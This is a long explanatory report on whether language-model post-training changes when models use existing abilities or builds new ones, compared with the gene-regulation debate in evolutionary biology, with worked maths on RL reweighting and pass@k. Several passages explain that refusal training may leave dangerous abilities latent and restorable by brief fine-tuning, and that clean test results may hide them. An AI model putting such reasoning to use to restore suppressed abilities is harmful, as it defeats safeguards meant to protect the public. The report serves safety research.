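# Does post-training change when a language model uses its abilities, or the abilities themselves? Evidence and consequences for safety

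## What post-training does, and two accounts of it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two broad phases. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The second is post-training, which covers all the later training that shapes behaviour. It turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and works through problems.

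Researchers disagree about what post-training does inside the network. On one account, it mostly changes regulation, meaning when and how strongly the model uses mechanisms that pretraining built. On the other, it builds new mechanisms or rebuilds old ones. Biologists similarly disagree about whether evolution works mainly through changes in gene regulation or in what the genes make.

### From base model to assistant

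Pretraining text includes books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. The developer repeatedly shows the network the start of a document and adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is the base model. Predicting the next token well requires many other abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs a method for long multiplication, and to continue a story, it needs some representation of what the characters want.

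A base model continues documents rather than answering requests. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, illustrates this with two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models correctly name George W. Bush. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then continues with governors, senators, executive orders and scraps of web-page metadata, while Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

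Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. These can come from people or from another model, usually a stronger one. Training on another model's responses is called distillation. Most of the roughly one million examples in the Tülu 3 recipe come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

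Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, so that the preferred response becomes more likely.

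Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs and rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human feedback. In the newer variety, which produced the current "reasoning" models, the reward comes from an automated check, such as whether the final number is right or whether the program passes its tests.

The amount of post-training varies widely between models. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, used about 10,000 examples for SFT and 31,000 prompts for RL. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 147,000 GPU hours on RL for its R1 model, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. According to the RLHF Book, RL's share has grown since then.

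### Weights, activations and attention heads

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers that the network computes as a particular text passes through its stack of layers. The same weights produce different activations for different prompts, so changing the prompt can change behaviour a good deal without any training.

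Each layer contains several attention heads. When the model processes a token, a head gives each earlier token a share of its attention and brings information from those tokens to the current position. Some of the head's weights determine how it distributes attention, and others determine what information it moves. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, study heads whose function is fairly easy to interpret. Their prompts are multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and they call a head that attends mostly to the letter in the hint a reader head. A circuit is a small set of connected components like these that together produce a behaviour. Layers also contain blocks that process each position separately, and researchers think these blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge.

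### Regulation, composition and machinery

Refusal is the clearest example of regulation. Suppose a base model can explain how to pick a lock, but the post-trained model declines to. If the knowledge is still in the weights and training has changed only when the model uses it, the change is regulatory.

An example of a change in machinery is learning facts that the model never saw in pretraining, such as the staff list of a company founded after pretraining ended. No prompt can draw these facts out of the base model's weights, so a model that recites them after fine-tuning has stored something new. It is hard to be sure, though, that the facts really were new. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a sensible check, which is to ask each base model 1,000 questions about the facts before any fine-tuning. The base models got between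 3.8 and 6 percent right, and for the most careful runs the experimenters removed every fact that a base model already got right.

However, a model that answers wrongly may still have partly stored the fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studies medical terms and their code numbers in a standard catalogue. A base model has partly stored some of these pairs, while others rarely appear in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on a partly stored fact may do little more than make it retrievable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also raises this possibility in its review of earlier work. If that is all fine-tuning does in these cases, it would be closer to regulation.

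Composition lies in between. The model already has the separate skills, and post-training joins them into a procedure that it could not carry out before. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses a toy version with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 58213 into 82135 and then into 12135; in the opposite order they give 82138. A model can perform each operation without fail and still be unable to do both in sequence. Composition fits the regulation account in that every part is old, and the machinery account in that the procedure is new, so it is better to treat it as a separate category.

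Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue against matching the two accounts to training methods, with SFT as mere imitation and RL as discovery. SFT can use responses from any source, and responses distilled from a stronger model may carry skills that the student lacks. RL that keeps close to the base model may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

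Few people hold either account in a pure form. Lambert's 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, compares the base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. The team gets them at the start of the season and spends the year extracting speed from them. This view is related to the 2023 superficial alignment hypothesis, that pretraining supplies almost all knowledge and later training supplies format, although Lambert thinks "superficial" undersells the change. The essay also presents the opposing argument, that post-training teaches specific skills. Lambert has since moved partway toward that argument. In the current text of the RLHF Book, he expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for lighter post-training, and not for the heavy RL used in frontier models.

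Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defend a version of the selection account that concerns character. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, rather than building it from scratch. Anthropic leaves open whether this account will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

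### Three levels of the claim

The claim that post-training only changes regulation can be about the outputs a model can produce, its internal mechanisms, or how much effort it takes to bring a behaviour back. People conflate these meanings, but the claim could be true in one sense and false in another.

At the level of outputs, the claim is that the post-trained model gives no answer that the base model could not have given. Li and Liu show why a better test score cannot settle this. Consider RL with a penalty for straying from the base model. The ideal result of such training is

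q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β),

where p₀ is the probability that the base model gives to response y after prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward (and rescaled so that the total is one). Now let β be 0.1, and let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. The factor in favour of the right answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model gave a certain wrong answer a thousand times as often as the right one, the trained model gives the right one 22 times as often as the wrong one. The score leaps, and yet the base model could have produced every one of these responses.

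A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so strictly speaking it could have produced nearly anything. Li and Liu therefore use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can produce in practice, within a finite budget of samples and search.

The claim about mechanisms is separate, and repeated sampling can be misleading about it. A base model might occasionally guess the right answer, while the post-trained model works it out with a circuit that training built. Sampling would then suggest that training only regulated an existing ability, even though the circuit is new. Training can also strengthen an existing mechanism so much that the model produces outputs that would not appear in any feasible number of samples from the base model. Sampling would then suggest a new mechanism, even though the mechanism is old.

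The third level is how much information it takes to reach an ability, which has a precise measure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some fine-tuning data or a small set of weight changes, so all three can be measured on one scale. Researchers cannot compute the true minimum, but each working program they write sets an upper limit on it. A short program that works therefore proves that little information was needed to reach the ability, but failure to find one is only weak evidence that more was needed.

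How much a model must change to show an ability can also help distinguish a latent ability from an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two may give the same test results before any fine-tuning. They propose measuring how much generalizable information a model absorbs from the training examples, since this amount should change differently for eliciting and teaching as the data grow. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a cruder but more practical test. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, let only a small random fraction of the trainable weights change, and compare the model with a control. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more fully under this restriction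 than one that does not.

The answer matters for safety because much safety training aims to stop a model from doing things such as explaining how to make a weapon. If that training changes only when the model uses an ability, the ability is still in the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore it. Donoway and colleagues note that bringing out a latent ability may take little data and computing power, which puts it within reach of people with limited resources, whereas the barrier to teaching a new ability is higher and easier to predict. A clean test result would also be weaker evidence of safety, since the model could have the ability without showing it. Developers would then have reason to intervene earlier, by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining or, as Marks and colleagues recommend, by adding stories about well-behaved AI. If post-training can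 change the abilities themselves, safety training might remove one for good, but RL might also create abilities or goals that no examination of the base model would have revealed.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the strong form of each account. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to bring out a behaviour without changing the weights.

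| Kind of evidence | If post-training changes regulation | If post-training changes machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The base model catches up as k grows | The post-trained model solves problems that the base model misses even at very large k |
| Small models with known skills | Training improves only what pretraining had already supplied | Training produces skills that the experimenter had left out |
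| Comparing the insides | The same circuits do the work before and after; what differs is how strongly they act, and when | Circuits appear that the base model lacks, or old ones take on new functions |
| Rebuilding from the base model | A prompt, a steering vector or a few examples close most of the gap | Only a large amount of new information closes it |
| Attempts to undo training | A suppressed behaviour returns after brief fine-tuning | Restoring a removed behaviour costs about as much as teaching it from nothing |
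| Changes to pretraining data | What pretraining omits stays missing, and its tendencies persist | Post-training fills the gaps and overwrites the tendencies |

Qu proposes measuring two things in the base model before post-training starts: how often it samples a complete correct solution, and how reliably it performs each step when given that step alone. If both are high, RL should mainly amplify, so single-attempt accuracy should rise while pass@k at large k barely changes. If the steps are reliable but complete solutions are rare, successful training should compose the steps, raising both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k at large k. If the steps are missing too, RL has almost nothing to reward, and the model first needs demonstrations or further training on text.

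The internal comparisons need experiments as well as inspection, because two circuits can look alike and behave differently. Gupta and colleagues use two kinds of transplant. In one, they copy the base model's weights for certain attention heads into the post-trained model, which should change the behaviour if post-training built it into those weights. In the other, they keep the weights fixed and run one training checkpoint with the attention patterns that another produces on the same prompt. This tests whether a difference in where the heads look explains a difference in behaviour. Neither transplant completely isolates the part being tested. A copied head still takes its input from the other layers of the model that receives it, so if the behaviour doesn't change, the experiment rules out only the copied weights as its source.

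## The biological debate: changes in gene regulation or in the genes' products

For about fifty years, evolutionary biologists have argued over whether species differ mainly because they make different proteins, or because they make much the same proteins at different times, places and amounts. Researchers have traced more than a thousand visible differences to particular mutations, but biologists still disagree, partly because the answer depends on which traits they count and how they look for the mutations.

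### Genes, proteins and enhancers

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. Proteins carry oxygen, digest food, form tissue and do most of a cell's other work. One part of the gene, the coding region, specifies the protein's sequence of amino acids. Other stretches of DNA nearby affect when and where cells make the protein, and how much they make. Some of these stretches, called enhancers, raise the gene's activity when proteins called transcription factors attach to them.

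Nearly all of an animal's cells contain the same DNA, and a nerve cell differs from a muscle cell because different genes are active in it. A gene that functions in several parts of the body often has several enhancers. The fruit fly gene *yellow*, which affects dark pigment, has separate enhancers for the wing and the abdomen.

A coding change is a mutation that alters the protein a gene encodes, while a cis-regulatory change is a mutation in the DNA near a gene that alters when, where or how much the cell uses that gene. Stern and Orgogozo (2008) point out in *The Loci of Evolution* that biologists often conflate the claim that species differ mainly in the activity of their genes with the claim that the mutations responsible lie mainly in cis-regulatory DNA. The first claim can be true without the second, because a coding change in a transcription factor, a protein that controls other genes,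 can also alter those genes' activity. In one Moroccan population of fruit flies, extra bristles are associated with higher activity of the gene *scute*, and the cause is a coding change in a transcription factor that controls *scute*. A difference in gene activity is therefore only weak evidence about where the mutation is.

### The argument for regulation

In 1975 Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson compared a large set of human and chimpanzee proteins and found that their sequences differed by only about 1 percent. They thought this was too little to explain the differences in anatomy and behaviour, and proposed that most of these came from changes in gene regulation. Carroll, in *Evolution at Two Levels*, a review written for their paper's thirtieth anniversary, notes that the proposal rested entirely on negative evidence, because King and Wilson had judged the proteins too similar but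 had no regulatory mutations to show. The protein differences may also be enough to explain most of the contrast, since Stern and Orgogozo cite an estimate of about 60,000 differences between the two species that change an amino acid.

The main positive argument for regulatory change is based on pleiotropy, where one gene or mutation affects several traits. Many of the proteins that shape a body work in several tissues. A coding change alters such a protein everywhere, so a change that improves the jaw may well damage the heart. A change to an enhancer that acts only in the jaw does not affect the heart. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, so the ones that last should more often be regulatory.

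To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose a protein works in five tissues and a random change has a one in ten chance of being tolerable in each. If the chances are independent, a coding change is tolerable in all five tissues one time in 100,000, while a change to a single-tissue enhancer is tolerable one time in ten. Enhancer changes lose this advantage if the protein works in only one tissue or if the enhancer is active in all five.

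Carroll limits the claim to anatomy. There is ample evidence that coding changes matter in physiology, for example in animal vision, respiration and digestion. There are clear exceptions in anatomy too, such as coding changes in the receptor MC1R, which alter the colour of scales, fur and feathers in a wide range of species. Carroll's explanation is that MC1R does little besides control pigment, so a change to it has few side effects. This fits the pleiotropy argument well, but it also shows that the argument favours regulatory DNA only where regulatory changes have fewer side effects than coding changes.

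### Hoekstra and Coyne's objections

Hoekstra and Coyne (2007), in *The Locus of Evolution*, attack both the theory and the evidence. They see no theoretical or empirical reason to expect anatomy to evolve by different genetic mechanisms from physiology and other traits. If they are right, defenders of the general claim can't set aside the many coding changes in physiology, which count against it.

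They also deny that coding changes must have widespread side effects. Gene duplication is the most notable way to avoid them. When a copying error gives an animal two copies of a gene, one copy can keep its old function while the other changes. Carroll had already argued that duplication is too rare to explain most changes in form. Its estimated rate, about once per gene per 100 million years, is too slow to account for the differences among the 300,000 known species of beetle. The number of Hox genes, which lay out the body from head to tail, also seems to have stayed fairly stable in arthropods and four-limbed vertebrates for perhaps 500 million years, while their bodies diversified enormously. This is a good reply about duplication, but coding changes could still avoid widespread side effects in other ways, such as by occurring in genes that have only one function.

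More recent work challenges the idea that enhancers have only one job. In their 2024 review *Beyond modular enhancers*, McDonald and Reed trace that idea to experiments in which researchers attach an enhancer to a gene for a visible protein and watch where the protein appears. These experiments show where an enhancer can switch a gene on, but not what else the animal needs the enhancer for. When researchers delete an enhancer from a living animal, several traits often change. Few deletion studies exist so far, and some deletions may remove more than one enhancer. Even so, regulatory changes probably have more side effects than the original argument assumed.

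Hoekstra and Coyne note that many genome-wide studies had found signs of adaptation in coding regions, including those of transcription factors, whereas few had examined regulatory regions. This imbalance justifies doubt that regulatory changes predominate, but it is weak evidence that they don't. Their criticism of single-gene studies is more damaging. The most widely cited regulatory cases were of animals losing a trait, and nobody had pinpointed the regulatory site that changed. Many studies of coding changes, by contrast, had found the mutation and confirmed its effect by experiment. Hoekstra and Coyne conclude that the claim for regulation may be true but is "at best premature", and they expect both kinds of change to matter, with a substantial share for changes in proteins.

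### Counting the known cases

To try to settle the debate, Stern and Orgogozo collected 331 mutations that biologists had tied to evolved differences in animals and plants. They classed about 22 percent of them, or roughly 73, as cis-regulatory. But among changes in form that separate species or larger groups, cis-regulatory mutations outnumbered coding ones. At that level, they also predominated among genes that act before the last stage of a cell's specialization.

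*The Genetic Basis of a Rare Flower Color Polymorphism in Mimulus lewisii* reports that Stern and Orgogozo found a higher share of null coding mutations, which destroy the protein's function, in variation within species than in differences between species. They suggested that a mutation that lasts long enough to distinguish species has probably passed through many environments. A null mutation may be useful in one environment but is less likely to persist through all of them.

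Later data broadly agree. The paper *>2000 genes and mutations associated with natural phenotypic changes* presents Gephebase, an online catalogue that covers wild, domesticated and experimental populations. The catalogue still contains more known coding than cis-regulatory cases. In 2019, 1,281 of its roughly 2,100 mutations were coding. It also shows fewer null mutations and more cis-regulatory ones over longer spans of evolution. Null mutations made up 42 percent of the coding changes from domestication, 27 percent of those within wild species and 11 percent of those between species. Belgian Blue cattle, for example, owe their huge muscles to a broken gene that also makes calving harder, a side effect that breeders accepted but that a wild population might not have survived.

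None of these figures comes from a random sample of evolutionary changes. Pardo-Diaz, Salazar and Jiggins (2015), in *Towards the identification of the loci of adaptive evolution*, describe three ways to search for the genetic changes behind adaptation. Researchers can start from a trait and look for DNA markers that go with it in a varied population or in the offspring of a cross. They can start from the genome and look for traces of selection without knowing which trait it acted on. Or they can start from a gene that affects a similar trait in another species, which tends to turn up the same genes repeatedly. All three favour mutations with large effects. Because the first method doesn't work between distant species that cannot interbreed, part of the contrast between short and long timescales may come from the search methods.

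Coding changes are also easier to recognize. A biologist can often tell from the sequence alone how a mutation alters a protein, but usually can't tell which regulatory changes matter. Carroll gives the example of FOXP2, a gene whose mutations can cause a speech disorder in people. One team compared the protein's sequence in birds that learn songs and birds that don't, found no consistent difference, and concluded that there was no evidence that the gene had a role in the evolution of vocal learning. Another team measured the gene's activity and found that it rises in a brain area that song learners need and other birds lack. This result is only a correlation, but comparing protein sequences could not have detected it.

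Researchers also disagree about the shares partly because they define the categories differently. *The molecular basis of phenotypic evolution*, by Lin, Ferreira and Yuan, describes a monkeyflower mutation that makes the petals paler by reducing how much of a protein the cell makes from each RNA copy of the gene, without changing the protein's sequence. Lin and colleagues count this as neither a coding nor a cis-regulatory change, because they reserve "cis-regulatory" for DNA that controls the making of RNA copies. It would be cis-regulatory under Stern and Orgogozo's broader definition. In 2023, *Mutational scans reveal differential evolvability of Drosophila promoters and enhancers* still described the relative contribution of the two kinds of change as under debate.

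### How sticklebacks lost their pelvic spines

The threespine stickleback is a small fish. Sticklebacks that live in the sea have a pair of sharp spines on the pelvis, but many freshwater populations have independently lost them. *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* gives the usual explanation that invertebrate predators, which are more common in fresh water, can grab young fish by the spines.

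Geneticists crossed fish with and without a pelvis, and traced the difference to the region around a gene called *Pitx1*. Its protein is a transcription factor that helps to form hindlimbs and several other tissues. The gene's coding region was the same in both kinds of fish. In fish without a pelvis, the gene was active elsewhere in the body but not in the tissue that would have formed the pelvis. Writing in 2005, Carroll inferred that a regulatory mutation had switched it off there, but nobody had yet found the mutation.

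Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive evolution of pelvic reduction in sticklebacks by recurrent deletion*, found that several populations had lost a stretch of DNA containing an enhancer that activates *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis. To test whether this loss caused the pelvic reduction, the team joined a working copy of the enhancer to the *Pitx1* coding sequence and added it to the eggs of fish from a population without a pelvis. The resulting fish grew pelvic structures. These findings fit the pleiotropy argument, because laboratory animals that lack *Pitx1* altogether die, whereas losing this enhancer removes one structure. The DNA around the deleted enhancer also shows signs that selection favoured the deletion.

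This answers Hoekstra and Coyne's complaint that nobody had pinpointed a regulatory site, but not their complaint about trait loss, because the fish lost a structure rather than gaining one. Biologists can learn little about how a pelvis first evolved from an enhancer change that removes an existing one.

Low pleiotropy may also be only part of the reason the same change happened so often. Gephebase lists nine independent deletions in this region, and *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* gives evidence that the DNA there breaks unusually easily, so mutation kept supplying the same deletion for selection to act on. Fragility is unlikely to be the full explanation either, because *Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* reports independent deletions in the same enhancer in other groups of fish with reduced pelvic fins.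 The gene also has a second pelvic enhancer on its other side, which Thompson, Capellini and colleagues (2018) reported in *A novel enhancer near the Pitx1 gene influences development and evolution*.

### When unused genes decay

The experiment worked because the fish still had everything else they needed to build a pelvis. Freshwater populations are young by evolutionary standards, and *Pitx1* itself was still in use elsewhere in the body. Once a gene stops being useful, selection stops removing the mutations that damage it, and they build up until the gene no longer works.

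The gene for enamelin, a protein that mammals need to make tooth enamel, is an example. Several groups of mammals have lost their enamel or their teeth. *Molecular Decay of the Tooth Gene Enamelin (ENAM) Mirrors the Loss* reports disabling mutations in this gene in all the armadillos examined. The study also measured selection on the gene in the standard way, by dividing the rate of mutations that change an amino acid by the rate of mutations that don't, each adjusted for the number of opportunities. A ratio well below 1 means that selection is removing changes to the protein, and a ratio of 1 means that it has stopped. According to *Molecular Tooth Decay*, a commentary on the study, the ratio was 0.51 where the gene still worked and 1.02 where it no longer did. No lineage in the study regained enamel after the gene had decayed.

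In 1994 Charles Marshall, Elizabeth Raff and Rudolf Raff estimated how long an unused gene remains recoverable. According to *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches*, their result makes the return of a lost form highly improbable after more than 10 million years. The time depends heavily on the length of the sequence. In *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) report simulations in which the chance of reviving a long coding sequence falls sharply after about one million years. Short pieces of DNA, such as the sites where transcription factors attach, can remain recoverable for tens of millions of years.

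These limits apply to genes that have no other use. Forni and colleagues describe many cases where a trait disappeared but much of the machinery behind it survived, often because other traits needed it. Primates lost the ability to make vitamin C when the last enzyme in the pathway broke, but the rest of the pathway is intact because other essential processes need it. Birds have had no teeth for tens of millions of years, but they keep part of the ability to grow them. Experimenters can make chicken embryos start to grow teeth. The early steps probably survive because feathers and scales use them too. The experimental teeth have no enamel or dentine, since the genes for those materials have decayed.

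Some traits that seem lost are only inactive under certain conditions. Biologists long thought that most parasitoid wasps, whose larvae feed on other insects, had been unable to make fat for over 200 million years. At least one species, *Leptopilina heterotoma*, makes fat when its host contains little and stops when the host contains plenty. Tests on fatty hosts alone would wrongly suggest that it had lost the ability.

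### How far the comparison with networks goes

The biologists discussed above write about organisms, and the comparisons with language models that follow are this report's. A small change might get a model that declines to explain lock-picking to explain it again, much as the enhancer brought back the stickleback's pelvis. But networks differ from genomes in ways that affect what the biology can tell us.

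A biologist can delete an enhancer without changing the protein, but a neural network has no comparable division between regulatory and coding parts. Attention patterns are the closest candidate for regulation, but the information one head moves can affect where a head in a later layer attends, so the same weights can produce one mechanism's output and control another mechanism's use. The *scute* mutation is similarly ambiguous because it changed the product of one gene and the regulation of another. In both biology and neural networks, it helps to ask separately where a change is and what it does. Finding that post-training altered the weights that control attention wouldn't show that the model's abilities were unchanged, nor would finding changes in other weights show that it had gained new ones.

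Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, also works differently from mutation and selection. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection then acts on whole organisms. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the training objective, then adjusts many weights at once in the direction that should improve it. A change that needs many coordinated adjustments is hard to reach by random mutation but may be easy for gradient descent. Post-training also usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so it has no close counterpart to gene duplication.

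The pleiotropy argument is weaker for networks than for animals. An animal needs its heart, lungs and jaw to survive, so selection acts against damage to any of them. Post-training penalizes damage only if it affects the training objective. A run that rewards correct mathematics may harm a model's Portuguese without lowering the reward. A penalty for diverging from the base model, like the one in Li and Liu's formula, restores some of the pressure against damage, but only on the prompts used in training. There may be other reasons to expect post-training to reuse old mechanisms, the simplest being that a small adjustment to something that already works can improve the reward quickly, but that is a separate argument and needs evidence from networks.

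Domestication may be a closer parallel to post-training than evolution in the wild is. People choose a few traits, select hard for them over a short time and accept side effects. The high share of broken genes in domesticated species suggests that such selection can damage genes' products as well as change how genes are regulated. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since a breeder has to select among random mutations, unlike a developer.

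The biological idea of decay applies least well to language models, because weights don't mutate randomly while a model is in use, and an unused mechanism can stay unchanged indefinitely. Further training can weaken it in two ways. One is weight decay, a technique in some training methods that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes one part in a million, so 10,000 steps would shrink an otherwise untouched weight by only about 1 percent. The other is overwriting, which is probably the greater danger, because training on a new task can change weights that an old mechanism also needs. In animals, an unused trait tends to persist if it shares parts with a useful one. In networks, sharing can also endanger the old mechanism, unless training keeps the shared parts working as before.

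The comparison with biology still suggests what kind of answer to look for. In evolution, the mix of changes in gene regulation and in gene products varies with the trait and the timescale. Post-training may likewise change when a model refuses while building new procedures for mathematics, and a short run may have different effects from a long one. But we can't use the biology to predict which way the mix will shift with more post-training. Regulatory changes become more prominent over longer spans of evolution, whereas Lambert expects heavier post-training to go further beyond eliciting existing abilities.

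The biology also suggests that losses may be partial, as with the chicken's teeth without enamel. A model might keep the general chemistry behind a dangerous procedure, because ordinary questions use it, but lose a few specific details that no other task requires. Testing only the whole procedure would not show how much of the ability remains, or how little might be needed to restore the rest.

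## Sampling tests: can the base model already produce the answer?

A post-trained model often solves problems that its base model gets wrong. If the base model gets them right once in every few hundred tries, training may only have made a rare answer common. Researchers test this by letting both models attempt each problem many times. In mathematics, the base model usually solves as many of the problems as the post-trained model given enough attempts, which favours the view that post-training changes when a model uses its abilities, not the abilities themselves. The evidence is more mixed for models that use tools.

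### How far reweighting can go

RL often combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then searches for the response probabilities q that maximize

E[R(x,y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from q. The second is the penalty strength β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The solution is Li and Liu's reweighting formula, which multiplies each response's old probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

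With the same values as before (β = 0.1, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), the right answer's weight is multiplied by about 22,000. If the base model gave that answer a probability of 0.001, its weight becomes 22, against 0.999 for all the wrong answers together. Its new probability is therefore about 0.96. An answer that starts at 10⁻¹² gets the same increase but still appears only about once in 45 million tries.

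This limit isn't fixed. A smaller β gives a larger boost. Some training methods drop the penalty, and others periodically reset it to measure distance from the current model instead of the original one. Three rounds at β = 0.1, each starting from the result of the last, would in theory raise the answer's probability from 10⁻¹² to about 0.91.

In practice there is a tighter limit, because RL can only reward answers that the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If one of eight answers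 is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem.

If the model gives an answer once in a thousand samples, a group of eight samples will include that answer only 0.8 percent of the time. The model can still improve on such a problem, but mostly through what it learns from other problems.

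### What counts as within reach

Li and Liu's term "accessible support" is meant to capture this practical limit. They divide post-training into four regimes according to how easily the base model reaches the behaviour that training is after:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation:** The base model already produces the behaviour fairly often, and training makes it dependable. Much instruction following and formatting belongs here.
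- **Tail reweighting:** The behaviour is rare but turns up under repeated sampling, like the one-in-a-thousand answer above.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** Success requires a series of unlikely steps, as in long reasoning or tool use, so ordinary sampling hardly ever gets to the end. Search, rewards for intermediate steps or feedback from tools can help the model get there.
- **Unsupported:** The base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, and training needs new information from somewhere else.

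Li and Liu count the first two categories as elicitation. They think strong cases of RL creating an ability are mostly barrier-crossing, and they credit the search or feedback as much as the reward. The categories are useful, but the lines between them depend on the sampling budget. A behaviour that appears once in 5,000 tries is in the tail at 20,000 samples but looks unreachable at 100. Li and Liu accept this, and offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to measure it.

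### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample has a 1 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 256 samples are wrong is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 percent, so pass@256 is about 92 percent. If the chance per sample is 0.1 percent, pass@256 is about 23 percent.

Drawing just k samples would give a noisy estimate for small k. Experimenters therefore usually draw a larger number n, count the c right answers, and compute

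pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a right one. When k equals n, it simply records whether any answer was right, so the estimate for a single problem is noisiest at the largest k, which is where the argument about new abilities takes place.

Post-training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 1 percent of the time, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. Pass@1 then rises from 1 to 50 percent, but pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 percent.

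A run of failures also doesn't prove that an ability is absent. After 256 failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1.2 percent. A safety tester who sees a model fail a dangerous task 100 times can rule out only success rates above roughly 3 percent.

### The base model catches up

The best-known sampling study is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL directly after pretraining. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples. This probably put the base models at a disadvantage, since they often format answers badly without examples.

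On six mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

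Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems and tracked the scores throughout. The table gives percentages for those problems and for 821 similar ones they held out.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
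| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell a little. This is roughly what tail reweighting predicts, plus some additional loss. Across six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7. A few ended slightly above the base model, but the differences are small enough that I'd call this a tie.

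Part of the loss occurs because the RL-trained model gives less varied answers. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

The study also tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. This fits Li and Liu's point that distillation can pass on skills the student lacks.

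*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the test to individual problems. It takes 29 grade-school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. However, its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5 percent, so these problems were not very hard for it even before RL.

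### Lucky guesses

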